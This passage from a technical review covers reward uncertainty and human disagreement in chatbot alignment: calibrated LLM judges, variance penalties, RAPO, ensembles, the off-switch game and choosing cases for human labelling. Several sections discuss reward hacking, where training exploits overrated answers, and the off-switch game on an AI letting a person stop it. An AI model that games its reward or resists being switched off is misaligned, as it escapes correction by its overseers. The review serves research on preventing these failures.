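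Training also made the stated shares depend less on the order of the answers. If a judge says that 80% prefer B when B comes second, and that 55% prefer A when A comes second, its prediction for B is 80% in one order and 45% in the other. The predicted variance for the same pair is 0.16 or 0.25, depending on the order. The two stated shares should add up to 100%, but before training, Qwen's were off by 35 percentage points on average. Training with the Brier reward reduced the average gap to about 10 points. A developer who can't train a judge can at least ask in both orders and average the two predictions.

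The only test of these preference predictions on human judgements used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs, each judged by three experts. After training with the Brier reward, Gemma agreed with the majority of the experts 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues did not compare Gemma's stated shares with the three separate votes, so the test is evidence that Gemma picks the right winner more often, but not that it can predict how many people disagree.

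### Predicting each annotator separately

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which fifteen teams predicted disagreement between annotators in four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

The organizers scored each predicted distribution by its distance from the human one, using the Wasserstein distance for numerical scales and the L1 (Manhattan) distance for the other datasets. The frequent baseline predicts the most common distribution in the training data for every item.

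| Dataset | Scale | Distance | Lowest | Frequent baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Irony, nine languages | Yes or no | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | -5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| Relation between two sentences | Three labels | Manhattan | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The improvement on irony is modest. For a yes-or-no label, the Manhattan distance counts the same gap twice, so a distance of 0.42 means the predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the frequent baseline. The organizers deliberately kept the baselines simple, and a constant prediction of the average distribution might have been harder to beat.

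Having few annotators also means that even a correct prediction has an expected distance above zero. Suppose half of all people would rate a reply 1 for sarcasm and half would rate it 3. With four raters, the correct distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.375 from the observed ratings, which is half of the winning system's 0.75.

The best systems beat the baselines by a wide margin on the paraphrase and sentence-relation datasets. In both datasets, the same four people labelled every item and explained their labels in writing, and the best systems used these explanations as input. An explanation can reveal the label, so if a system had the explanations for the test items, its task was much easier than predicting reactions to a new chatbot answer.

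The three top-ranked systems all predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions into a distribution. Opt-ICL, which ranked first overall, put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into the prompt. These examples helped a great deal, while information such as age and gender had a negligible effect. The spread of per-annotator predictions has a clearer meaning than the spread of repeated samples, because each prediction is about a different person.

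But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new annotators, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot developer usually wants to know how a large population will react, but has past ratings from only a small part of it. Accurate predictions for those raters would give the population's variance only if the raters were representative.

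### Why a narrow range of scores is a different problem

LLM judges often use less of the rating scale than people do. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For the median judge, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.454 times that of the human scores. This ratio describes how much scores vary from answer to answer. The released human ratings do not identify the raters, and the researchers merged them into a single reference, so the ratio does not measure how much people disagreed about the same answer and is not evidence that language models understate that disagreement.

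Variance calibration concerns only the spread among raters of the same answer. Suppose every rater gives one answer a 1 and another a 5, while a judge scores them 2.5 and 3.5. The judge's scores are a quarter as far apart as the human ratings, but the rating variance of each answer is 0. If the judge predicted a variance of 0 for both answers, its variance predictions would be perfect. Stretching its scores to 1 and 5 would correct the means without changing the variance predictions.

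A somewhat narrow range is even correct for a judge that predicts average ratings. Across a set of answers,

variance of one person's ratings = variance of the answers' means + average rating variance

A judge that predicted every mean perfectly would reproduce only the first term on the right. If raters use the scale similarly, the standard deviation of the judge's predictions divided by that of one person's ratings would equal the square root of the correlation between two people's ratings.

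A second dataset from Mukherjee and colleagues allows this comparison. It contains answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with three identified raters each. The correlation between two people's ratings was 0.357 for linguistic acceptability, 0.364 for hallucinations and 0.474 for task quality. Perfect predictions of the means would therefore have ratios of about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.69. The judges' ratios were 0.73, 0.78 and 0.69, so their range was not too narrow for this purpose. However, they gave high scores to different answers than people did. On linguistic acceptability, their scores had a correlation of 0.21 with individual people's ratings, compared with about 0.60 for perfect predictions of the means.

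Widening a judge's range does little to fix this. On the medical data, fine-tuning three open models raised their average ratio from 0.32 to 1.07, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had a correlation of 0.12, though this describes its scores, not its ability to forecast disagreement. Ni and colleagues and Li and colleagues asked for such forecasts from models dating from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

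A panel of different judges does have a spread of scores for each answer, which a researcher could compare with the spread among people. If the judges have similar standard deviations s and an average correlation r with one another, their average variance on one answer is about s^2(1 - r), ignoring differences in how high they score overall. For the second dataset, this formula gives a variance among the five judges of roughly 54% of the variance among people for linguistic acceptability, 63% for hallucinations and 42% for task quality. Using the panel's variance as a forecast would therefore understate human disagreement by about half on average. Rescaling could correct the average, but the forecast would be useful only if the judges disagreed about the same answers as people did, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not test.

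## Hedging: lowering the score of answers with uncertain reward

A developer can hedge by subtracting a penalty from the preference model's scores for answers with high predicted variance. The developer can then use the reduced scores to pick the best of several sampled answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the chatbot learns to give high-variance answers less often. Either way, the developer needs a rule for how much to subtract.

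### The cautious score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule from a worst-case argument. Suppose a model predicts a distribution p of possible rewards for an answer. An imagined opponent can replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays b times the KL divergence between the two, so large changes are expensive. The cautious score is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

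score = minimum over Q of (average reward under Q + b * KL divergence of Q from p)

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(-r/b), which moves weight towards low rewards, and dividing by E[exp(-r/b)], the average of exp(-r/b) under p, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of Q/p is then -r/b - log E[exp(-r/b)]. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under Q. Multiplied by b, its first term cancels the average reward, which leaves

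score = -b log E[exp(-r/b)]

For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, E[exp(-r/b)] equals exp(-m/b + v/(2b^2)), so

score = m - v/(2b)

The parameter b sets how much uncertainty about the reward lowers an answer's score. Suppose eight of ten preference models give an answer a reward of 3 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| b | Exact score | Gaussian formula |
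|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | -0.48 |

When b is large, the score is close to the mean. As b approaches 0, the exact score approaches the lowest reward any model gave. Three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores (taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean) are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula. The Gaussian formula becomes too pessimistic when b is small. At b = 0.25 it gives -0.48, although no model gave less than 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate more than a distribution's mean and variance from a handful of scores.

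The penalty for uncertainty is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which training finds answers that the preference model overrates. If overrated answers tend to have a high variance, the penalty lowers their scores more than those of other answers. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty, because the same paper also derives an optimistic score from a Bayesian argument. For a normal distribution, this score is m + v/(2b), which increases with uncertainty.

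### What a wrong variance does to the choice

Suppose b is 1 and a model predicts a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1.5 for answer A, and a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.2 for answer B. A scores 2.0 - 0.75 = 1.25 and B scores 1.5 - 0.1 = 1.40, so B wins. If A's true variance is 0.75, its score should have been 1.63, and A should have won. A wins whenever its variance is below 1.2, so the model picks the wrong answer if its prediction of 1.5 overstates the true variance by more than a quarter.

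In reinforcement learning, the effect is more gradual. With a KL penalty of weight b, the ideal chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/b). If A and B start out equally likely, training on the means alone gives A 62% of their combined probability. The cautious scores reduce this to 46%, but would reduce it only to 56% if they used A's true variance. Hahami and colleagues use the same b for the KL penalty and the caution, but note that a developer can set them separately.

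Some errors in the predicted variance are harmless or can be corrected by tuning. Adding the same amount to the variance of every answer to a prompt lowers all their scores equally, so their order stays the same. Multiplying every variance by a constant has the same effect as dividing b by that constant, so a developer can compensate by tuning b on held-out data. But tuning b cannot correct a model that overstates the variance of some answers and understates that of others.

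The ranking also depends on the unit of reward. Halving every mean and standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities of a Gaussian reward model unchanged, but the cautious scores become 0.81 for A and 0.73 for B, so A ranks higher. A variance learned only from comparisons therefore can't be used for this penalty unless the developer also tunes b. Ranking by a low quantile, as in distributional preference learning and the anchored model of Fang and colleagues, avoids this problem.

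Hahami and colleagues conclude that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the model's ignorance. They suggest that a freely tuned multiplier may have hidden miscalibration in earlier work, whereas the fixed multiplier 1/(2b) makes calibration essential. To improve calibration, they recommend keeping annotators' confidence levels and training with the Brier score, because in Bradley-Terry training on chosen and rejected answers, a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the variance has to be in practice.

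Sampling error alone can change which answer wins. If A's true variance across preference models is 0.75, the sample variance of five roughly normal scores exceeds 1.2 about 17% of the time, which would wrongly give B the win even if the means and B's variance were known exactly. With twenty models, this happens about 5% of the time.

### Ten reward models trained alike

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much identically trained reward models differ. Ten models scored answers from four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the median variance across the ten models for the better answer's score and for its lead over the worse answer.

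| Part of RewardBench | Score of the better answer | Difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Much of the variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points) comes from models that score both answers higher or lower than the others do. This doesn't affect which answer scores higher, and on the reasoning questions the difference between the two scores is almost the same across models. A developer who picks among answers to one prompt should therefore judge reliability by the variance of the score differences.

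These variances measure epistemic uncertainty in the models and don't directly measure disagreement among people. All ten models learned to estimate the same score from the same roughly 50,000 pairs. In one example, their scores varied widely for a correct answer to the question of who created Superman, though people have little reason to disagree about that answer.

Disagreement among the ten reward models also misses some of the uncertainty about an answer's reward. Banerjee and colleagues call the models independently trained, but the appendix describes ten final layers on top of one shared language model. They first trained the whole model with a single final layer, then froze everything except that layer and trained ten versions of it, with 20,480 parameters in total. If the shared part misrepresents an answer, the error affects all ten layers, and they can produce similar wrong scores.

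More varied ensembles only partly solve this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. According to the review of earlier work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even then all members share some failures. The review also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

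### Training that relies less on uncertain rewards

A developer can also use the variance to control how far training moves the chatbot, instead of subtracting it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward. The chatbot then stays closer to its old behaviour where the reward is less reliable.

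For each of seven combinations of a language model and a reward source, they trained 80 chatbots with this method and 80 with standard reinforcement learning. Their main measure was risk, the share of trained chatbots that did worse than the original model under a reward treated as the true one. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the risk was 29% for standard reinforcement learning and 5% for this method, judged by a larger reward model. The variance of the average reward across the 80 chatbots fell from 0.076 to 0.012, while the mean stayed about the same (0.31 and 0.34).

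In the other six combinations, rewards came from language models prompted to represent a diverse population and rate a text's aesthetic value. The models gave a range of scores on a scale from 1 to 100, with instructions to make the range wider if people were likely to disagree. During training, each reward was a random number from this range, and the midpoint served as the true reward. For example, a range from 40 to 60 gives a variance of 20^2/12, or about 33.

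The risk fell in all six cases, from 36% to 7% in the best one. In three of them it fell by only 5 to 7 points. The paper reports these reductions as statistically significant, but with 80 chatbots per group they have standard errors of 7 to 8 points, so they could be due to chance. More importantly, the experiment gave the rewards noise with exactly the stated variance. It therefore shows what the method can do when the variance is perfectly calibrated, but not whether the stated ranges match the disagreement among real people.

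In *Risk-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues propose a related method, risk-aware policy optimization (RAPO), which replaces each reward r with

(r - c) / v

where v is the variance of the reward and c is an average of the rewards in which reliable ones count for more. For answers A and B above, c is 1.56, and the new rewards are 0.29 for A and -0.29 for B. RAPO therefore still favours A, while the cautious score favours B. Dividing by the variance weakens the push towards or away from an uncertain answer, but subtracting the variance counts against the answer itself.

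A simulation added random noise to the known true rewards of 50 to 1,000 possible answers and moved a policy slightly towards the answers with higher noisy rewards. The policy ended up worse than before in 16% to 19% of cases without variance information, and in 5% to 7% when large variances limited its movement. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from each reward did not help (17% to 20%), and subtracting the full variance raised the share to between 20% and 33%. The noise was as likely to raise a reward as to lower it, so high variance did not indicate that an answer was overrated, and a penalty could only distort the ranking.

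The estimated variance also has to be reasonably accurate. In another simulation, the risk was 3.4% without variance information and 0.8% with the true variances. It was 2.3% with variances estimated from five reward models. With three, the estimates were so noisy that the risk was 5.2%, higher than with no variance information.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested RAPO on chatbots, treating a separate reward model trained on human judgements as the true reward. They trained twenty final layers on one language model, used one layer at a time as the reward, and estimated the variance from the other nineteen. The table shows the risk at the smallest and largest limits on how far a chatbot could move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

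| Chatbot and limit | Standard training | Subtracting 0.1 times the variance | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

RAPO clearly reduced the risk for the larger chatbot, and subtracting the variance made almost no difference. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper gives the number of Qwen results behind each percentage as about 20 in the text but 60 to 69 in a table. Chatbots under the same limit may also have moved by different amounts, because the limit is only a maximum.

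The size of the gain is also hard to attribute to the theory. In a test with 16 fixed answers to each of 512 prompts, the researchers could compute the best possible update exactly, and that update reduced the risk only from 29.2% to 23.5%. Their proof covers very small updates, and they acknowledge that training a real chatbot goes far beyond that range. The reward models were weak, since each final layer agreed with human choices on only 58.6% of held-out pairs. Relying on such weak models makes standard training riskier, so a developer with a better reward model might gain less from hedging.

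### Discounting by annotation variance

The methods so far respond to the reward model's ignorance. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also discounts rewards on which annotators disagree. The method divides the estimated value of an action by a number that grows with both kinds of uncertainty:

score = value / (1 + L * (0.5 * s_model + 0.5 * s_people))

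Here s_model is the standard deviation across an ensemble of value estimates, and s_people is the standard deviation across annotators. L, which is set to 2, controls how strongly the value is discounted. If both standard deviations are 1, a value of 10 becomes 3.3.

Three simulated annotators provided the annotations. In the main test, a simulated agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that also give points but count against the agent under the true objective. Each annotator reports a reward with random noise. For one annotator, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, while each of the other two has constant noise across the grid. The average variance across the three is therefore about eight times as high at the traps. The method avoids places where annotators disagree, and the experiment was designed so that they disagree most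 at the traps.

On the largest grid, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,290 times for a standard method, a reduction of 93.6%. But it may have done little besides avoid traps. On the smallest grid, its average true return was -4.0, the same as that of an agent that loses 0.1 on each of the 40 steps and never reaches the goal. The agent entered traps 4 times when it used only ensemble disagreement, 9 times when it used only annotator disagreement, and about 16 times when it used neither. Ensemble disagreement, which reflects the model's own uncertainty, was therefore the more useful signal, even though the test favoured annotator disagreement.

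Singha acknowledges that the method still needs a test with real human feedback. The method also assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree, which is reasonable if they disagree because some of them misjudge a fact, but not if they want different things.

### Answers that only a minority values

If people disagree because their needs differ, a variance penalty can suppress answers that matter a lot to a minority. Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan in Lisbon. A plan with step-free routes is worth 4.8 to the 20% of people who need them and 1.8 to everyone else. A plan full of crude jokes is worth 3 to 80% of people and 0 to the 20% it offends. Both plans have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 1.44. An ordinary plan is worth 2 to everyone.

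With b = 1, the Gaussian formula gives both the step-free plan and the joking one 1.68, so the ordinary plan scores highest. This protects the people who would have been offended, but withholds the step-free plan from those who need it. The variance is the same whether a minority loves an answer or hates it. The exact cautious score distinguishes the two cases because it gives extra weight only to low rewards. It is 1.43 for the joking plan and 2.01 for the step-free one, which narrowly beats the ordinary plan. A developer who wants to protect people from answers they would hate therefore needs to know the shape of the distribution as well as its variance.

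In related research on majority votes, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of the prompts in its dataset, at least two answers had majority support, so training on a single winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. *Hidden Consensus* also warns that valid minority views can disappear from the training signal in the same way. A variance penalty is a different mechanism, but it could make this problem worse.

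One reply is to penalize only the model's ignorance. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that predict upper and lower bounds for an answer's reward. These bounds are meant to reflect only ignorance, and the paper requires them to be calibrated. Using the lower bound as the score would leave the step-free plan at about 2.4 once the model had enough data to estimate its mean precisely. But the joking plan would keep the same score, so this method would not protect against answers that a minority hates. It may also disadvantage minorities at first, because the model is likely to have fewer judgements about answers that only a few people need. This disadvantage shrinks as the developer collects more of these judgements, whereas a penalty for disagreement does not.

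A developer can also keep a distribution of rewards instead of reducing it to one score. Each reward model in Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibrated ensembles represents one consistent point of view, so the developer can see that some of them score the step-free plan much higher than the ordinary one. The developer still has to decide how to use this information. Halpern and colleagues cite a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, which can keep a majority from overriding a minority, but they caution that it depends on stable and identifiable groups. In the Lisbon example, this method would choose the ordinary plan, because the people who don't need step-free routes value the step-free plan at only 1.8.

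A developer could also train the chatbot to vary its answers in proportion to what people want, but common training methods can undermine this. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines GRPO, which rewards each sampled answer for scoring higher than the others in its group. When the reward is for matching the spread of human opinion, this comparison pushes the chatbot towards the majority's answer. Sampling more answers per group does not remove this bias, so the paper proposes a correction to remove it.

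The developer can avoid choosing one plan for everyone by having the chatbot ask whether the user needs step-free routes. People who need them would get a plan worth 4.8 to them, and the rest could get the ordinary plan. The average would be 2.56, before subtracting the inconvenience of the question. But training has to reward such questions, and the LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tested scored clarifying questions lower than answers that covered several interpretations.

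## Deferring: which cases to send to a person

A question is worth asking if the answer improves the outcome enough to outweigh the inconvenience to the user. In the Lisbon example, asking about step-free routes raises the average value from 2.4 to 2.56, so the question is worth asking only if the inconvenience is less than 0.16. A system can make this comparison only if it has a good estimate of how uncertain it is about what the person wants.

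### The value of asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring in a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an act but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, do nothing (which is worth 0), or propose the act and let the person approve or stop it. Without asking, the best it can expect is the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. If it asks, and the person approves exactly those acts that have a positive value, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The difference is

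gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] - max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's belief about U. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the belief includes both helpful and harmful outcomes.

Suppose the belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5. If its standard deviation is 1, the act has a 31% chance of being harmful and asking gains about 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the chance of harm is 2% and the gain is about 0.002. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

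The break-even point is a standard deviation of about 0.53, or a variance of 0.28. If the correct variance is 1 and the robot estimates less than 0.28, it acts when it should ask and loses 0.15 on average. Asking unnecessarily is a smaller mistake, because it never loses more than the 0.05 penalty for a question.

Too much uncertainty does more harm when a robot also has to choose what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of the person's preferences. The person did best when the robot's belief had the variance that correct reasoning from the signal would give. When the variance was larger, the robot made less use of the signal, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

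The formula assumes that the person judges correctly. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who approves an act worth U with probability sigmoid(U/b), where a larger b means more mistakes. If b is 0.25, the person wrongly approves an act worth -0.5 about 12% of the time. For the belief with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the gain from asking then falls from 0.20 to 0.17. If b is 1, the person makes this mistake 38% of the time and the gain is 0, so asking doesn't help even if it takes no effort.

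*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and argues that normally distributed beliefs and this model of mistakes are usually unrealistic. The shape of the belief can matter as much as its variance. Suppose an answer is worth 2.5 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 1, but asking for approval gains nothing, because nobody would be better off without the answer. An answer worth 1 for 80% of users and -1.5 for the rest has the same mean and variance, but asking gains 0.3.

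### Why total uncertainty selects the wrong cases for labelling

If developers choose cases for experts to label by how close the predicted vote is to an even split, which is a natural rule, they ignore how much evidence each prediction is based on.

A Beta distribution conveniently describes a model's belief about the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B. Beta(3, 2) represents evidence equivalent to five votes, three for A and two for B, and Beta(60, 40) represents evidence equivalent to a hundred. Both predict a 60% chance that the next person prefers A, so the entropy of that prediction is 0.673 in both cases, close to the maximum of 0.693. But the standard deviation of the belief about the share is 0.20 for Beta(3, 2) and 0.05 for Beta(60, 40).

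One more vote moves the first prediction from 60% to either 67% or 50%, but it moves the second only to 60.4% or 59.4%. An expert's time is therefore useful in the first case and almost wasted in the second.

The entropy of the predicted vote splits into disagreement and ignorance, as the variance of a new rating does. For Beta(3, 2), disagreement is 0.583 and ignorance is 0.090. For Beta(60, 40), they are 0.668 and 0.005. Both pairs sum to 0.673, so the two cases tie when ranked by total entropy, but the first is far ahead when they are ranked by ignorance.

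### Estimating how far to trust a judge

Lail uses this distinction to decide which of an LLM judge's cases experts should label. The judge predicts what share of experts would choose each label. The method then estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth, a number called the trust. The belief about the true shares is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels:

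belief = Dirichlet(trust * predicted shares + label counts)

If the judge predicts 60% for A and 40% for B, and the trust is 5, the belief is Beta(3, 2). If one expert then chooses A and four choose B, the belief becomes Beta(4, 6), and the predicted share for A falls to 40%.

A regression estimates how much to trust the judge on each item from features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to labeled items. Its coefficients are the ones that make the existing labels most probable. If labels often contradict the judge on a certain kind of item, the estimated trust for that kind falls.

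The value of one more label then has a simple formula. It is the expected reduction in the squared error of the estimated shares:

value of one label = (1 - sum of squared predicted shares) / (trust + number of labels + 1)^2

The numerator is 0.48 for a 60-40 prediction. The value is 0.013 when the total evidence is worth five labels and 0.00005, about 280 times smaller, when it is worth a hundred.

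### A test with dice

Lail needed cases where ignorance and disagreement were both known exactly, to check whether the method can separate them. The first experiment used 500 three-sided dice with known biases, where each roll stood in for one expert's label. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very informative. The method then combined each prediction with up to ten actual rolls.

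Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true unpredictability of the dice and -0.12 with the error in the estimated shares. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the unpredictability and 0.66 with the error. As the number of rolls grew, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892.

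The judge's stated confidence did not indicate how accurate it was. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 90.9 for dice with no useful description and 0.4 for dice with a vague one, although the average error was almost the same (0.53 and 0.54). For dice with the most informative descriptions, the error was only 0.007, but confidence averaged 14.8. Across all the dice, higher confidence was associated with slightly larger errors.

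The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the regression received the type of description as a feature and so had direct information about how much the judge could know. A developer has no such label for a new question about people's preferences.

### ChaosNLI

The second experiment used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 human judgements. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced this dataset and found that the models of the time were almost always right on items where people agreed, but barely better than chance where agreement was low.

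Lail split each item's labels in half, using one half to fit the model and supply new labels, and the other to measure errors. Each item started with between 0 and 10 known labels. The error was the Manhattan distance between the predicted and observed shares. The judge's average error was 0.458, and its average stated confidence was 90.3. Two groups of 50 people differed by 0.158 on average, so most of the judge's error was not sampling error.

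Each selection rule then chose 10% of the items to receive new labels. The table shows how much error those labels removed in total.

| Rule for choosing 311 items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Highest value of one label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

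Ranking items by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking them by entropy, which did no better than random choice. The difference in total error removed was 6.8 (95% interval 1.7 to 11.9). Averaged over the 311 items, the improvement from new labels was modest, at about 0.05 with ignorance and 0.03 with entropy.

But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as ranking by ignorance. The two rules differed by 0.7, with an interval from -6.3 to 7.1. In the regression, each of the judge's predictions was worth about five labels, with little variation between items. When trust is nearly constant, ignorance depends mainly on how many labels an item already has. The experiment varied the number of labels by design, so the result doesn't show that the method can recognize items unfamiliar to the judge.

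The main comparison planned in advance used the value of one label, not estimated ignorance. Its advantage over entropy was 4.5, with an interval that included 0. The result for estimated ignorance is weaker evidence because it was the best of several exploratory comparisons. At a budget of 20%, ranking by ignorance had a larger advantage over entropy (12.8), but at budgets below 10% the comparison was inconclusive.

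Each experiment used only one judge and one prompt design, and the intervals don't account for how the results might change with other items. Lail works at Composo AI, an AI evaluation company, and so has a commercial interest in methods like this one. The code and data are public, so others can check the results. If some items have many more labels than others, a developer can start with the simpler rule of labelling those with the fewest.

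### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, apply the same idea to sending cases to a stronger model instead of a person. A fast preference model scores most pairs of answers. Its uncertainty score starts at 1 and rises as a pair becomes less like the training data. Pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but stronger reasoning model.

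Xu and colleagues use an uncertainty score that measures only the model's ignorance. They argue that a stronger judge cannot remove disagreement inherent in people's preferences, so a predicted split is not a reason to consult the judge. Their model scores pairs of answers because the scores of single answers have no fixed zero.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark.

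| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the stronger judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Sending every pair to the judge raised accuracy to 92.3% and 88.1%. Sending only 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs captured 86% of that gain. The selected pairs were harder and took the judge longer, but the method was still more accurate than random selection for about the same time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random selection.

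The effect on chatbots trained with these scores was less clear. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 28.1% with no pairs sent to the judge, 29.8% with 18.3% sent based on uncertainty, and 28.5% with a similar number sent at random. But sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, lower than sending none, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

These results support using ignorance to find the preference model's mistakes. They provide little evidence about contested preferences, because the benchmarks treat one answer in every pair as correct. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as well, which would also produce new training data where it would most help the preference model.

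### Abstaining when the model differs from the crowd

An earlier method, *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), uses disagreement directly. It trains one model to predict the majority's label and another to predict how people's votes are distributed, and abstains if the two predictions are far apart. For example, it would withhold a label that the first model gives 95% confidence if the second predicts a 55-45 split.

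If both models predict 55-45, the distance is 0, so a system using distance alone would answer even though nearly half of people would disagree. Khurana and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the first model's prediction to the score. The combined score is high both when the first model is overconfident and when it predicts a real split, so a developer can't tell from the score whether more labels would help.

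On 312 test items from ChaosNLI, the best version could answer 76% of items at 80% accuracy, compared with 62% for a system that used only the first model's confidence. At 90% accuracy, the figures were 36% and 8%. On hate speech, the method did about as well as the simpler system on familiar data and better on three other datasets. The ChaosNLI results depended on having about 100 labels for each training item, which few datasets of chatbot answers have.

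Khurana and colleagues distinguish abstaining from learning to defer. Abstaining relies on the assumption that whoever takes over will do better. A system that learns to defer also estimates how well the expert will do, and passes on a case only if the expert is likely to be more accurate than the system. The difference matters most on divisive items. If people split 55-45, a randomly chosen expert agrees with the majority only 55% of the time, so asking one expert does little to settle the case.

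### Judging with a guaranteed rate of agreement

Developers who use LLM judges often want a limit on how many verdicts people would reject. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets a confidence threshold that provides such a limit. The judge evaluates a pair only if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and the system gives no verdict if no judge is confident enough.

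Simulating several annotators gives a measure of the judge's confidence. The judge evaluates each pair of answers five times, each time after reading a different annotator's example judgements, and its confidence is the average probability it assigns to the preferred answer. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

They set the threshold with a few hundred human judgements, starting with the strictest value and relaxing it step by step. At each step, they calculate a 90% confidence upper limit on the true disagreement rate, and they stop before this limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement and 100 cases pass the threshold. Five disagreements give an upper limit of about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable, but six would put the limit above 10%.

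With a target of 90% agreement with the human majority, the system judged 55.7% of pairs of Reddit post summaries and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 with its confidence threshold set to 90% judged 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits.

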